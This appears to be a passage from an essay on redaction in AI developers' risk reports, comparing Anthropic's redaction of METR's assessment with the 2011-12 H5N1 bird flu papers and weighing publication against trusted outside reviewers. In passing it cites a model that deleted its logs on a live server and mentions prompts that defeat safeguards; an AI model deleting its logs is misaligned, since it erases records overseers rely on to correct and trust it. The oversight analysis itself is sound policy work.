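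Old evidence can still help readers judge the people who described it, as the research on hedge funds' hidden shares showed. If Anthropic published its 2025 estimate of effective compute in a few years, readers would learn whether METR had been right to find the redaction reasonable, though they would learn little about Anthropic's newest models.

Once a model is public, outsiders can test it more easily than they can test a drug. The trial of Tamiflu in primary care needed 3,266 patients, whereas a researcher with access to a model can often repeat an experiment in hours. So a developer that redacts a test score but publishes the method hides rather little about a public model.

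Outsiders can't replace the missing score for a model that only employees use. AI that speeds up research is used largely inside the company, so this gap affects one of the most important claims in a risk report. METR could assess the AI agents that four companies used internally in early 2026 only because the companies took part. A drug company, by contrast, can't stop a university from running a new trial of a drug already on sale.

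### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two research teams submitted papers showing that H5N1 bird flu could be made to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. About 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus rarely passed from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent one paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent the other to *Science*.

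The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, for advice. In December the board recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the work. Its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) describes the advice as non-binding and says the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

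The board members called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences and said it was unanimous. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints their official explanation. The board had no product to protect, and the researchers wanted to publish, so nobody had reason to suspect that the redactions would hide weak results.

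The plan depended on restricted access because the details could help laboratories worldwide watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Both journals' editors said they would not decide whether to cut the papers until the government explained how genuine researchers could get the missing information, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization invited 22 people to discuss the problem. They read the full and redacted versions of the two papers under tight security. They asked who should qualify for access, which organisation should decide, and whether the details could stay confidential once many laboratories had them, but found no practical answer that would work quickly. Some thought knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, since the methods were not new. The group agreed that redaction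 was not viable for these papers because the information was urgently needed, but that a system for restricted access might be necessary in future.

The government still had no such system when the board met again in March to consider revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could improve surveillance. They also worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States appeared to withhold useful health information. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone who wanted to cause harm, and that health agencies couldn't yet make much use of it.

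The US government accepted the majority's advice on 20 April (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*). The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier apply for an export permit before resubmitting the paper. He applied under protest and received the permit shortly afterwards (NPR, 2012).

The lack of a workable access system was only one reason for the reversal. The researchers had also clarified how dangerous the modified virus was, and security officials had given NSABB a classified briefing. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) later acknowledged that such decisions depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

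### What changes when disclosure is dangerous

When a rival learns a trade secret, most of the loss falls on the company that owned it. Lawmakers can require the company to bear that loss in return for the right to sell its product. If an attacker learns how to start a pandemic, the victims will be people who had no part in the decision to publish, and no court could make up for the harm. But secrecy could harm the same people if it slowed the detection of a natural pandemic. EMA can start from a presumption that trial results should be public, but that presumption is harder to defend when publication and secrecy could both lead to deaths.

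Some information also stays dangerous for a long time. The SEC can make a fund reveal its holdings after a year because the fund has usually finished buying by then, whereas a workable plan for a weapon may still help an attacker decades later. Other dangers are temporary. The board suggested that it might be appropriate to delay publishing some findings until countermeasures were widely available. An AI developer could similarly publish a prompt that defeats its safeguards after fixing them, provided the prompt doesn't also work on other companies' models. Readers can't tell from a redaction marked only "public safety" whether the danger will last.

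Describing the missing text can also be risky. A company that writes "price redacted" in a contract tells its rivals almost nothing, but METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing the information itself. An honest developer may sometimes be unable to say anything more useful than "redacted", and readers who haven't seen the full text can't distinguish that from a dishonest redaction.

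Checking AI reports in confidence should be easier than sharing the bird flu details was. Before the board's March meeting, the organisers had to obtain special export licences from the US and Dutch governments so that international experts could read the papers. NPR's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that the experts saw only paper copies and had to return them. This awkward arrangement worked, but the US government failed at the much larger task of supplying the details to laboratories in many countries. A few reviewers can check a redacted claim about AI risk, so wide sharing would be necessary only if many developers needed the hidden evidence to make their own models safer.

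### Reasons that are both commercial and about safety

Anthropic said it redacted METR's November assessment because the information could accelerate other AI developers. A company that cared only about profit could give the same reason as one that sincerely feared faster AI progress. Even if the reason is true, readers can't tell from it which motive Anthropic acted on when choosing what to cut.

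This reason for redacting also covers a great deal. Almost any detail of how a leading developer trains its models might help another developer, so a company that applied it consistently would redact most of its good news as well as its bad news. To see how this affects a reader's suspicions, suppose again, as in the earlier model of redacted contracts, that one document in five contains bad news and that companies always redact it, but that they now redact good news 90% of the time.

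Of 100 documents, 20 are bad, and companies redact all of them. They also redact 72 of the 80 good ones. The chance that a redacted document contains bad news is:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2 / 0.92 ≈ 22%

The reader started with a 20% estimate that the news was bad, so they have learned almost nothing from the redaction. When companies redacted only 30% of good news, the estimate was 45%. A blanket reason for redacting therefore protects honest companies from unfair suspicion, but it also protects dishonest ones.

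The concern that disclosure might accelerate other developers justifies some redactions better than others. A rival could learn something from the scores of unreleased models or from an analysis of what is slowing research, but much less from the fact that a model had deleted its logs on a live server. If a developer gave this reason for redacting that fact, readers should be about as suspicious as they would be of a contract with a hidden end date.

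Even where the need to protect methods from rivals applies, it is strongest when secrecy harms the public most. If AI has made a company's research three times as fast, its methods are worth far more to rivals than if AI had barely sped it up, and the public has more reason to want the evidence.

Outsiders can learn something about a company's motives by checking whether it shows the evidence in confidence to non-competitors, such as a parliamentary committee, and whether it keeps similar information secret when publishing it would attract customers or investors. Anthropic's admission to investors that it had met its risk threshold shows little about its motives, because a company about to sell shares has to disclose material facts.

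A time limit would be another useful test. Rivals will probably discover or surpass many of today's training methods within a few years. A developer that still wanted to hide the evidence after that would need a reason other than acceleration.

### Publishing the evidence or trusting a reviewer

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust them not to lie, but would not have to accept their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra thinks it is too early to focus on verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove, and that the field first needs much more concrete evidence about the risks and what companies are doing to manage them.

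Cotra expects developers to benefit as well as the public. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, which are often too vague for them to copy that work. Outside scientists could also contribute more. A loss of control over AI could harm them, but they stand to gain less than company employees from moving fast, so they might prefer a different balance between safety and speed.

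Cotra's strongest argument is that published evidence lets people evaluate the evaluators, which makes it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a lenient one. The Tamiflu dispute supports this, because readers could trace the two teams' disagreement about hospital admissions largely to which patients each had counted. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can trace their differences over the pace of research so precisely.

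Cotra accepts some limits on disclosure. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as Cotra can. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, was heavily redacted and fell far short of this standard. An evaluator can't publish its evidence if the developer controls what it may release.

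Pursuing Cotra's aims also risks speeding up AI progress, which could be dangerous. If a report describes safety training in enough detail for a rival to copy it, the rival may also learn how to train a more capable model. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes an extreme proposal from the AI Futures Project to address this through an international agreement, under which the United States and China would regulate advanced AI together. To a first approximation, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher could see, and the countries could agree to ban work that looked dangerous. Helping a rival would matter less if the two governments jointly controlled the pace. Without such a deal, a company that published everything might speed up the race. Even with one, information that could help someone build a weapon would need protection.

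The argument for trusted reviewers is that they can examine evidence that can't safely be made public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information behind the company's safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company has therefore started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. It is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

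A reviewer inside a company can ask questions that no published document answers. In 2025, for example, METR's questions uncovered a mistake about training that Anthropic had missed. Reviewers can also develop the expertise to interpret ambiguous results, and they can examine evidence that is too dangerous to publish.

But reviewers with greater access may be able to publish less of what they see, as METR found in November. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic redacted nothing from it.

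A reviewer who objects publicly can restore much of the information that a blanket reason removes. In the example above, 20 of the 92 redacted documents contained bad news. Suppose a reviewer reads all 92 and publicly objects to 15 of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Of the 77 documents without an objection, five are bad, or about 6%. If a timid reviewer objects to just five of the bad ones, 15 of the remaining 87 are bad, or 17%, which is only slightly lower than the 22% with no reviewer.

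Critics doubt that reviewers will be bold enough to challenge companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The rules' employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers, and the rules can't remove a reviewer's incentive to please a company in the hope of being invited back. In a deliberately extreme example, Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister works for the company under review and offers him a job at four times his salary. METR's criticism of Anthropic in May is evidence that a reviewer who wants further access can still object. But a reviewer under pressure could stop pursuing an awkward question without writing anything false, and readers wouldn't know.

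Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But any reviewer needs the company's cooperation to do this work. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

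Each reviewer is also another place secrets can leak from. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and tried to reach METR's internal data in May through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they call it by a codename. These precautions make leaks less likely, but they also leave fewer colleagues to spot mistakes.

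The case for relying on reviewers is strongest for evidence that would help an attacker, while Cotra's case for publication applies best to test results and incidents that would mainly embarrass the developer. It is harder to decide whether to publish evidence about how fast AI is speeding up research, because it could help rivals, but the public needs it to judge the danger.

Reviewers who can't publish such evidence can still show how much they disagreed about their conclusions. The bird flu board published its vote on Fouchier's paper and the minority's reasons, so people who had never seen the paper could learn why a third of the voting members thought publication was too dangerous.
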